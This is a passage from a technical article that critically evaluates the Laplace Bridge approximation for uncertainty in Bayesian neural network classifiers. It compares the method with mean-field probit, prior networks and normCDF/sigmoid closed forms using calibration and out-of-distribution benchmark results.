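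In practice the shift in the means may be small. Hobbhahn and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The softmax loss doesn't depend on the sum of the logits, so weight decay gradually pulls that sum towards zero.

### The normalised bridge

The second correction addresses the high-variance failure by rescaling the Gaussian:

$$c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K/2}}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_{kk},\qquad \mu'=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt c},\qquad \Sigma'=\frac{\Sigma}{c}.$$

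The paper's text describes the variance term as a mean, but its formula has a sum; the version above uses the mean. Rescaling always brings the average variance to $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is about 1.2 for three classes, 2.2 for ten and 7.1 for a hundred. A high variance now shrinks the mean logits and so affects the predicted probabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried several fixes and kept the one that met most of their criteria. They write that it is not derived from first principles, and that they included the factor $1/\sqrt{K/2}$ because they found that problems with more classes needed less correction.

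The table continues the three-class example. All its figures are calculated rather than experimental, with the zero-sum correction applied first. Here and below, "plain bridge" means the bridge with the zero-sum correction but without the rescaling.

| Variance $s$ | True average | Plain bridge | Normalised bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | over 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
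| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The normalised bridge is much more accurate at high variance but much less accurate at low variance. At $s=0.1$ the rescaling multiplies the mean logits by about 4.3, and as $s$ shrinks the estimate tends to 1 instead of 0.909. The rescaling enlarges the mean logits whenever the average variance is below $\sqrt{K/2}$, a threshold that rises with the number of classes. In the 100-class example with a variance of 1, the true average is about 0.92, while the plain bridge gives 0.24 and the normalised bridge gives more than 0.999.

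For the two-class gap with mean 2 and standard deviation 4, the normalised bridge gives 0.73, closer to the true 0.68 than the plain bridge's 0.88. This is consistent with the near-perfect fit that Hobbhahn and colleagues report on the two-crescents toy problem.

### The out-of-distribution benchmark

To test the bridge on real networks, Hobbhahn and colleagues trained classifiers on one data set and tested them on images from another. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and tested it on FMNIST (clothes), notMNIST (letters in many fonts) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). They also trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and tested each network on the other two data sets.

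For each of the nine pairs, they used two versions of the last-layer Laplace approximation. The diagonal version treats the weights as independent, while the Kronecker-factored version uses the matrices $U$ and $V$ described earlier. They compared the Dirichlet's mean with the average of 100 samples.

The first measure was AUROC, which shows how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bridge mostly scored close to sampling, within 0.03 in 29 of 36 comparisons (nine pairs, two covariances and two versions of the bridge). The largest loss was for the plain bridge on notMNIST, where AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.912.

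The second measure was expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better:

| Trained on → tested on | Diagonal: sampling | Diagonal: plain bridge | Diagonal: normalised | Kronecker: sampling | Kronecker: plain bridge | Kronecker: normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST → FMNIST | 0.464 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.390 | 0.553 | 0.364 |
| MNIST → notMNIST | 0.396 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.294 |
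| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.429 | 0.617 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.619 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.379 | 0.691 | 0.220 | 0.577 | 0.670 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.309 | 0.652 | 0.155 | 0.447 | 0.635 | 0.327 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.583 | 0.659 | 0.575 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.474 | 0.239 | 0.834 | 0.479 | 0.202 | 0.855 |
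| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.470 | 0.207 | 0.842 | 0.469 | 0.183 | 0.849 |

The normalised bridge has a lower ECE than sampling in four of the nine diagonal comparisons and seven of the nine Kronecker ones. On the CIFAR-100 network, however, its ECE is 0.83 to 0.86, compared with about 0.47 for sampling. The plain bridge has a lower ECE than sampling on the CIFAR-100 network, at 0.18 to 0.24, but a higher one everywhere else.

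Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the results of the bridge "or its normalized version" are comparable to sampling throughout. This conclusion relies on choosing the better version for each network. With that choice, the bridge has a lower ECE in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but the normalised version alone has a lower ECE in 11 and the plain version alone in only 4. A user would have to choose a version in advance, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

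The 100-class example suggests why CIFAR-100 is different. If the logits have roughly equal variances, the plain bridge makes the network look cautious on unfamiliar images by spreading too much probability over the many unlikely classes. Under the same condition, the normalised bridge makes the network overconfident by stretching the logits, unless their average variance exceeds 7.1. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the paper doesn't report the variances.

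It is also unclear what ECE measures on such images. ECE normally groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. But a photograph of a shirt has no correct answer among ten digits. If every prediction counts as wrong, the ECE is the average confidence. Average confidence is about 0.1 higher than the ECE where the paper lists both numbers for ten-class networks. This gap would make sense if the code compared the predictions with unrelated labels and about one in ten matched by chance.

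A low ECE in this table mainly means low confidence, so a method can score well by assigning low confidence to every input. The diagonal normalised bridge has the lowest ECEs for the CIFAR-10 network, 0.220 and 0.155. But its average confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images is 0.517, while the network classifies 95.4 percent of them correctly.

The bridge should match sampling as closely as possible, because both estimate the same average and 100 samples are enough to estimate it well. A large difference in ECE therefore points to an error in the bridge, even when the bridge has the lower ECE. Averaged over the 18 comparisons, the difference is 0.19 for the plain bridge and 0.13 for the normalised one. Without the CIFAR-100 network, the normalised bridge's average falls to 0.06, which is fairly good, but the plain bridge's is still 0.16.

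The AUROC results are weaker evidence for the bridge than they seem, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the images. With a Kronecker-factored covariance, the input only scales all the variances by the same factor, which cancels from the plain bridge's mean just as $s$ did. The plain bridge's confidence therefore depends on the image only through the mean logits, which the ordinary network already computes. Yet its AUROC is within 0.03 of sampling in seven of the nine Kronecker comparisons, so the mean logits apparently account for most of the performance on this benchmark. The table omits the ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much the bridge or sampling adds.

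### The proposition that the published paper omits

The early version of the paper also had a theoretical argument that the bridge preserves uncertainty. This was the proposition mentioned earlier, that a class's Dirichlet variance rises with its logit's variance if $\alpha_k$ is large enough. With $b$ for the sum of the other parameters, the exact condition is

$$\alpha_k>\frac{\sqrt{(1+b)(1+9b)}-(1+b)}{4}.$$

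Hobbhahn and colleagues found that, for the CIFAR-10 network, the condition held for 99.8 percent of familiar images, 92.5 percent of CIFAR-100 images and 83.2 percent of SVHN images. For the CIFAR-100 network, it held for 66.2 percent of familiar images, 21.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 16.6 percent of SVHN images. For that network, the guarantee therefore did not cover most unfamiliar images, where uncertainty matters most. This fits the bridge's average confidence on those two unfamiliar sets, about 0.21 and 0.17 in the early version, because the condition requires a mean probability of at least about a third.

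They correctly noted that the approximation can still be good when the condition fails. But they also wrote that meeting the condition implies a good approximation, which doesn't follow, because the proposition concerns only the direction in which the variance changes. In the three-class example, the second class meets the condition at every $s$, yet its mean is wrong at almost every $s$.

The published version omits the proposition and the counts. The early version concluded that the method "both theoretically and empirically preserves predictive uncertainty", while the published one claims only that it does so empirically.

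### Hobbhahn's verdict

When the paper was accepted in 2022, Hobbhahn rewrote his blog post about it and added a personal opinion. He wrote that the longer he had worked with the bridge, the more he realised that "the approximation just isn't that good". His reasons were that the method has some theoretical problems, that it is very easy to construct examples where it does badly, and that even with the corrections its quality is poor in some relevant cases. He advised readers to work on something more promising.

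Hobbhahn conceded that the bridge might still suit someone who needs an uncertainty estimate and cares much more about speed than accuracy, though he thought such cases had become rare. He also found it a thought-provoking way to look at Bayesian networks, because it suggests that many ways to get predictive uncertainty remain unexplored.

The paper, published the same year with Hobbhahn as first author, describes the bridge in its conclusion as an "attractive, low-cost, high-quality alternative to Monte Carlo sampling". Hobbhahn's doctoral thesis is also more favourable than the blog post. Hobbhahn presents the bridge in the abstract as an application of a broader method, Laplace Matching, which has a "small fixed approximation error". The error is fixed, but the examples above show that it isn't always small.

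Hobbhahn explained the contrast by saying the publishing environment didn't let him be as honest in a paper as on his blog. The calculations and the benchmark support the blog post's judgement more than the paper's. Hennig, the paper's senior author, also co-wrote *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, which says the bridge "severely underperforms Monte Carlo sampling".

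## The case for other closed forms

Other formulas also avoid sampling. One takes about as little arithmetic as the Laplace Bridge and works on the same trained networks, but it gives only the class probabilities, not a distribution over them. Other methods provide a Dirichlet distribution over these probabilities, but require training the network differently.

### The mean-field approximation

The mean-field approximation, or multi-class probit approximation, shrinks each mean logit according to its variance and then applies the softmax:

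$$p(y=k\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{m_k}}{\sum_l e^{m_l}},\qquad m_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\Sigma_{kk}}}.$$

It extends an older two-class formula that approximates the average of the logistic curve $\rho(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$ over a Gaussian variable $Y$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The logistic curve looks much like $\Phi$, the standard normal distribution function, whose average is known exactly. $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $y$, so its average over $Y$ is the probability that $Z-Y$ is negative, which is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$. Rescaling $\Phi$ to match the slope of the logistic curve at zero introduces the factor $\pi/8$ and gives the approximation $\rho(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8})$. For the earlier logit gap with mean 2 and standard deviation 4, this gives 0.68, which is correct to two decimals.

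To handle more classes, Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, write the softmax in terms of two-class comparisons:

$$\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}=\Big(2-K+\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{1}{\rho(z_k-z_i)}\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is exact, because $1/\rho(y)=1+e^{-y}$. The approximation replaces each $\rho(z_k-z_i)$ with its average. Lu and colleagues give three versions, which differ in the variance they assign to the gap $z_k-z_i$. The simplest uses only $\Sigma_{kk}$, the second uses $\Sigma_{kk}+\Sigma_{ii}$, and the third uses $\Sigma_{kk}+\Sigma_{ii}-2\Sigma_{ik}$. The results may not add to one, so a final step rescales them.

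When the variances are zero, all three versions return the softmax of the mean logits, as they should. As the variances grow, the shrunken logits approach zero and each probability approaches $1/K$. Lu and colleagues compare this to temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. Here the divisor depends on the input and the class.

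The table returns to the three-class example with means $(-1,2,-1)$ and equal variances. The mean-field columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Variance $s$ | True average | Normalised bridge | Mean-field, simplest version | Mean-field, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | over 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
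| 100 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Both versions are close to the true average at every variance, and the second is slightly better here. With many classes, the simplest version can be more accurate. In the earlier 100-class example with a variance of 1, the true average is about 0.92. The simplest version gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.80, because the second version counts the noise in each of the other 99 logits in full, although most of that noise averages out. Both are much closer than the plain bridge, which gives 0.24.

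The formula at the start of this section divides each logit by a number that depends on that logit's variance. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the formula's probabilities, although it doesn't change the softmax. For three logits with means of 0 and variances of 4, 1 and 1, the formula gives the first class a probability of one third. If the means are all 5 instead, it gives 0.14. Lu and colleagues' simplest version avoids this flaw by using the differences between logits, and it gives one third in both cases. The flaw probably matters little for networks whose logits nearly sum to zero.

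Lu and colleagues tested the mean-field approximation on a network trained on MNIST. Its AUROC for separating digits from notMNIST letters was 0.969, compared with 0.935 for sampling with 20 samples, 0.956 with 100 and 0.962 with 500. They conclude that mean-field outperforms sampling, but sampling converges to the exact average, so mean-field's advantage must come from the use of too few samples or from errors in the formula that happen to help. They also tuned two scaling constants on held-out data, which could compensate for some of the formula's errors. The results still show that the method is useful in practice. On ImageNet its ECE was 0.009, against 0.021 for temperature scaling and 0.031 for an ensemble of five networks, although the ensemble classified more images correctly.

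Mean-field returns $K$ probabilities but not the spread of each one, so someone who wants a percentile or the variance of a class's probability still needs samples or a Dirichlet.

### Mean-field against the normalised bridge

Hobbhahn and colleagues compared mean-field with the normalised bridge on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These are the ECEs:

| Trained on → tested on | Diagonal: mean-field | Diagonal: normalised bridge | Kronecker: mean-field | Kronecker: normalised bridge |
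| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.883 | 0.018 |
| MNIST → FMNIST | 0.523 | 0.498 | 0.032 | 0.364 |
| MNIST → notMNIST | 0.488 | 0.360 | 0.043 | 0.294 |
| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.012 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.083 | 0.433 | 0.404 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.394 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.327 |

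With a diagonal covariance, mean-field is better on familiar images and the bridge has the lower ECE on unfamiliar ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat that lower ECE as an advantage of the bridge, but on CIFAR-10 it comes from the bridge's low confidence on every input. The two methods match the ECE of sampling about equally well on the five unfamiliar sets, with average differences of 0.080 for mean-field and 0.084 for the bridge. Mean-field is overconfident on all five, and the bridge is mostly underconfident.

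With a Kronecker-factored covariance, the CIFAR-10 pattern reverses. On unfamiliar data, the bridge has the better AUROC in four of five comparisons, but mean-field has the lower ECE in all five. Hobbhahn and colleagues' claim that the bridge's advantage on such data "still holds" is therefore true of AUROC but not of ECE. The mistake is easy to make because the ECE and log-likelihood headings in their Kronecker table appear to be swapped; the table above corrects for this.

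Mean-field's low ECEs in the Kronecker columns are also poor evidence that the method works well, because even on MNIST's own test digits its average confidence is 0.105, barely above the 0.1 of a random guess. Its ECE differs from that of sampling by 0.32 on average across the unfamiliar sets, compared with 0.06 for the bridge.

One likely cause is noise shared by all the logits, which the zero-sum correction removes for the bridge. This noise doesn't affect the softmax, so only the prior limits it, not the training data. A Kronecker-factored covariance can include it, and the simplest mean-field formula treats it like any other variance. Adding shared noise of variance 100 to the three-class example with $s=1$ leaves the true average at 0.84 but lowers the formula's estimate from 0.86 to 0.44. Lu and colleagues' third version still gives 0.83, because it uses the variance of the gaps between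 logits.

If this explanation is right, the Kronecker results reflect a missing correction more than a weakness of mean-field itself. Either way, the comparison doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the normalised bridge outperforms the multi-class probit approximation.

### Networks that output a Dirichlet

Another approach drops the Gaussian and trains the network to output the Dirichlet parameters directly. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed one example, prior networks, in 2018. They are usually trained to output a narrow Dirichlet on familiar inputs and a flat one on a set of unfamiliar inputs. At prediction time, they need one forward pass and no further approximation.

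Hobbhahn and colleagues compared a prior network with the normalised bridge on MNIST, using a diagonal covariance. The prior network had the lower ECE on all three unfamiliar sets, for example 0.212 against 0.498 on FMNIST. Its AUROC was higher on FMNIST and KMNIST but lower on notMNIST, at 0.938 against 0.955. On the familiar digits the bridge was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.184. They argue that the two methods have different purposes, since the bridge works on an existing network while a prior network needs training from scratch. This difference matters to anyone who has already trained a large model.

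A deeper problem with learning the spread from labels is that their likelihood depends only on the Dirichlet's mean, so narrow and wide Dirichlets with the same mean fit the labels equally well. Evidential deep learning, a related family of methods, averages a loss over the Dirichlet instead. For squared error or cross-entropy, that average is lower for a narrower Dirichlet with the same mean. These methods therefore need an extra penalty to keep the network from becoming too certain, and the spread depends heavily on the penalty's strength.

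*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, by Bálint Mucsányi, Nathaël Da Costa and Philipp Hennig, cites four papers as showing that evidential methods are unreliable for estimating uncertainty. It also tests two such methods, EDL and PostNet. Their ECEs on CIFAR-10 were 0.041 and 0.046, about four times the ECE of sampling from a Laplace approximation.

### Changing the output function

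Mucsányi and colleagues keep the Gaussian over the logits but replace the exponential in the softmax with a function $\varphi$ that stays between zero and one, either $\Phi$ (which they call normCDF) or the logistic curve $\rho$ (the sigmoid). With $\varphi=\Phi$, the average of each numerator is exact, and the predictive probability is approximately

$$p(y=k\mid x)\approx\frac{\Phi\big(\mu_k/\sqrt{1+\Sigma_{kk}}\big)}{\sum_l\Phi\big(\mu_l/\sqrt{1+\Sigma_{ll}}\big)}.$$

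The normCDF formula's only approximation is to treat the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. The sigmoid version replaces $\Phi$ with $\rho$ and $\Sigma_{kk}$ with $\frac{\pi}{8}\Sigma_{kk}$, and adds the small error of the two-class formula. For three classes with mean logits $(1.5,-1.5,-1.5)$, the normCDF formula gives the first class a probability of 0.87 when the variances are zero and 0.63 when they are 3.

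The same trick works badly with the exponential. Its average is $e^{\mu_k+\Sigma_{kk}/2}$, so equal variances cancel and leave the ordinary softmax prediction. The sum in the denominator can also vary much more than a sum of terms between zero and one, which makes the ratio step inaccurate. Mucsányi and colleagues saw this sum reach the order of billions during training.

They prove a bound on the error for the sigmoid version, provided that the logit means and variances stay within a bounded range. The KL divergence between the true and approximate probabilities is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the worst error of the two-class formula within that range and doesn't grow with the number of classes. The other shrinks to zero as the variance of the denominator does. The proof doesn't extend to normCDF, because $\Phi$ falls towards zero so fast that some averages in the proof may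 be infinite. The theorem also doesn't give a numerical bound for any particular network, since the constant in the second term is unspecified.

To get a Dirichlet, Mucsányi and colleagues match moments. If a class's probability $P_k$ really comes from a Dirichlet, then

$$\frac{\mathbb E[P_k]-\mathbb E[P_k^2]}{\mathbb E[P_k^2]-\mathbb E[P_k]^2}=\sum_l\alpha_l .$$

Mucsányi and colleagues also have closed forms for the second moments (exact numerators for normCDF, approximate ones for the sigmoid), so they can estimate this ratio for every class. The estimates generally differ between classes, so they take the geometric mean as the total and multiply it by the predictive probabilities to get the Dirichlet parameters. Unlike with the bridge, the differences therefore affect only the spread, not the mean. But like the bridge's Dirichlet, the result can't represent correlations between classes.

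#### Results

In a synthetic test, Mucsányi and colleagues drew 100 random sets of logit means and standard deviations and compared each approximation with 10,000 samples. Their two closed forms came closer to the truth than the existing ones. The test covers only mild uncertainty, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 for the softmax methods. They also limited sampling to 10,000 random numbers, which allows only ten draws at 1000 classes.

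On ImageNet they measured the KL divergence from the predictive probabilities estimated with 10,000 samples, which they again treated as the truth. The second column of the table gives ECEs on CIFAR-10 with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

| Method | KL divergence, ImageNet | ECE, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NormCDF, closed form | 0.0057 | 0.007 |
| Sigmoid, closed form | 0.0064 | – |
| Softmax, mean-field | 0.033 | 0.012 |
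| Softmax, Laplace Bridge | 1.79 | 0.593 |
| Softmax, 100 samples | – | 0.010 |

The KL column measures each method's error against the true average for its own output function, so it reflects the quality of the approximation rather than of the network. Mean-field's error is about six times normCDF's, but the bridge's is more than fifty times mean-field's.

These tests use a normalised bridge, so the known failure of the plain bridge can't explain the figures. However, the formula Mucsányi and colleagues print rescales by the *sum* of the variances instead of their average, as does Hobbhahn and colleagues' equation. Using the sum shrinks the mean logits by a further factor of $\sqrt K$, about 3 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand.

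Whether the rescaling uses the average variance or the sum of the variances makes a large difference. For ten independent logits with variance 1, one of which has a mean 8 higher than the others, the true average probability of that class is about 0.99. Rescaling by the average variance gives more than 0.999, and rescaling by the sum gives 0.37.

The CIFAR-10 result fits this kind of underconfidence. Other CIFAR-10 networks in the paper are about 90 percent accurate, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most about 0.1. Large logit variances could also make the average-based version underconfident, and the code may differ from the printed formula. But if the code uses the sum, the worst published figures for the bridge come from a variant that was probably unintended.

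#### The price

The new output functions require training. Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks from scratch, using a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For ImageNet, they started from a softmax-trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs. This takes less compute than training from scratch, but someone who can't retrain the model still can't use the method.

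In return, the network may improve. With a Laplace approximation on a small vision transformer, normCDF raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.6 to 80.7 percent and lowered the average negative log-likelihood from 0.820 to 0.796. The sigmoid did about as well on ImageNet, but its log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 was worse than the softmax's. The Dirichlet adds little further improvement. For detecting slightly corrupted ImageNet images, uncertainty scores from the Dirichlet beat those from 1000 samples by less than 0.01 in AUROC.

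Speed is a weak reason to retrain. Mucsányi and colleagues found that drawing 1000 samples on a graphics card, with a diagonal covariance, took 6 to 8 percent of a ResNet-50's total prediction time. Drawing 100 samples took about 1 percent with large batches and 6 percent for single images. Hobbhahn and colleagues had earlier timed a smaller network, where 1000 samples took 94 percent of the total.

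### What the software libraries recommend

*Laplace Redux* (2021), with Kristiadi as joint first author and Hennig as last author, introduced *laplace*, a PyTorch library. For classification, the library offers sampling, the multi-class probit approximation and the bridge. Probit is the default because, in tests on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, it gave the best balance of quality and computation with a last-layer Laplace approximation. Sampling was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar data. The bridge requires the same amount of computation as probit but "typically provides inferior results". The tests probably used the plain bridge, since the paper with the normalised version came out a year later.

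The default combines probit with a Kronecker-factored covariance, the pairing that failed on MNIST in Hobbhahn and colleagues' test. It also tunes the strength of the prior, which would limit the shared noise and may be why the problem didn't appear.

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, offer sampling, the bridge and all three mean-field versions. They remark that the bridge is often best calibrated at large variances. This is less puzzling than it seemed, because *laplax* uses the normalised version, which responds to the variance. But its printed formula also has the sum. In the three-class example, that formula gives 0.41 at a variance of 10 and 0.36 at 100, where the true averages are 0.60 and 0.42. It is no longer overconfident, but the simplest mean-field version is closer at both variances, giving 0.66 and 0.45. Weber and colleagues report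 no experiment that compares the formulas, so their remark has little support.

### The Gaussian or the integral

All these formulas approximate the same last step, so even a perfect one would inherit any error in the Gaussian over the weights. Results in *Laplace Redux* indicate how much that Gaussian matters. The paper reports two versions of the last-layer Laplace approximation that both use probit but compute the covariance differently. Average confidence on unfamiliar images was 69.0 percent with one and 55.7 percent with the other for the CIFAR-10 network, and 67.5 and 56.1 percent, respectively, for MNIST.

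Hobbhahn and colleagues repeated their MNIST tests with uncertainty in all the layers instead of only the last. This lowered the ECE of sampling on unfamiliar images by 0.08 to 0.15. In the last-layer tests, replacing sampling with the normalised bridge had changed this ECE by only 0.03 to 0.07, while the plain bridge had changed it by up to 0.27.

These differences measure how sensitive the predictions are, not which Gaussian is closest to the true distribution over the weights. But they suggest that once the formula for the last step is reasonably accurate, a better Gaussian is likely to help more than a better formula. With the plain bridge, though, the last step can easily be the larger source of error.
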